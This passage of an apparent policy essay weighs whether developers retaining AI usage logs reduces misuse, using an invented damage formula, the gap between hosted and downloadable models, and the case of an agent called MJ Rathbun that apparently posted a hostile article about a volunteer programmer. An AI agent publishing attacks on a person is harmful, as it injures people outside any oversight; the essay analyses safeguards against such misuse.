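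The usual reply is that the best hosted models are more capable than anything one can download, so an attacker who leaves gives something up. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. Suppose 100 attackers would use a hosted model, and the developer would stop 20 of them without retained logs but half of those who remain if it keeps logs. If a share d leaves, and an attacker with a downloadable model does k times as much damage as one with a hosted model, then

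damage with retention = 50(1 − d) + 100kd

compared with 80 without retention. If downloadable models are just as useful to attackers (k = 1), retention makes things worse once more than 60% of the attackers leave. If k is below 0.8, it reduces the damage even if all of them leave. The figures are invented, but they show that displacement can weaken a retention rule without defeating it.

The gap between hosted and downloadable models depends on the task. Having the strongest model probably matters a lot for finding new flaws in a hospital's software, but hardly at all for writing a nasty article about a volunteer programmer or paying invoices. A rule limited to the most capable models would therefore mostly apply where an attacker would lose capability by switching to a downloadable model. It would also need regular review, because later downloadable models can usually do what only hosted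 models could do before, and the rule protects much less once they can.

Honest customers also leave, over confidentiality, and then no developer can tell them that someone is using their key or that other customers' agents have the same fault. It isn't clear that many go as far as running their own model. The organisations that held back from Fable 5 over Anthropic's June rule could keep using other hosted models, and Every's experience suggests that the upkeep puts people off. Storing the logs with the customer would remove much of the reason to leave, at least for firms that qualify.

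If MJ Rathbun had run on a downloadable model, no retention rule would have helped. GitHub would still have had its records and could have suspended the account. The most practical safeguard for people in Shambaugh's position may therefore be for services like GitHub to require every agent that posts in public to have a verified owner, whichever model it uses.
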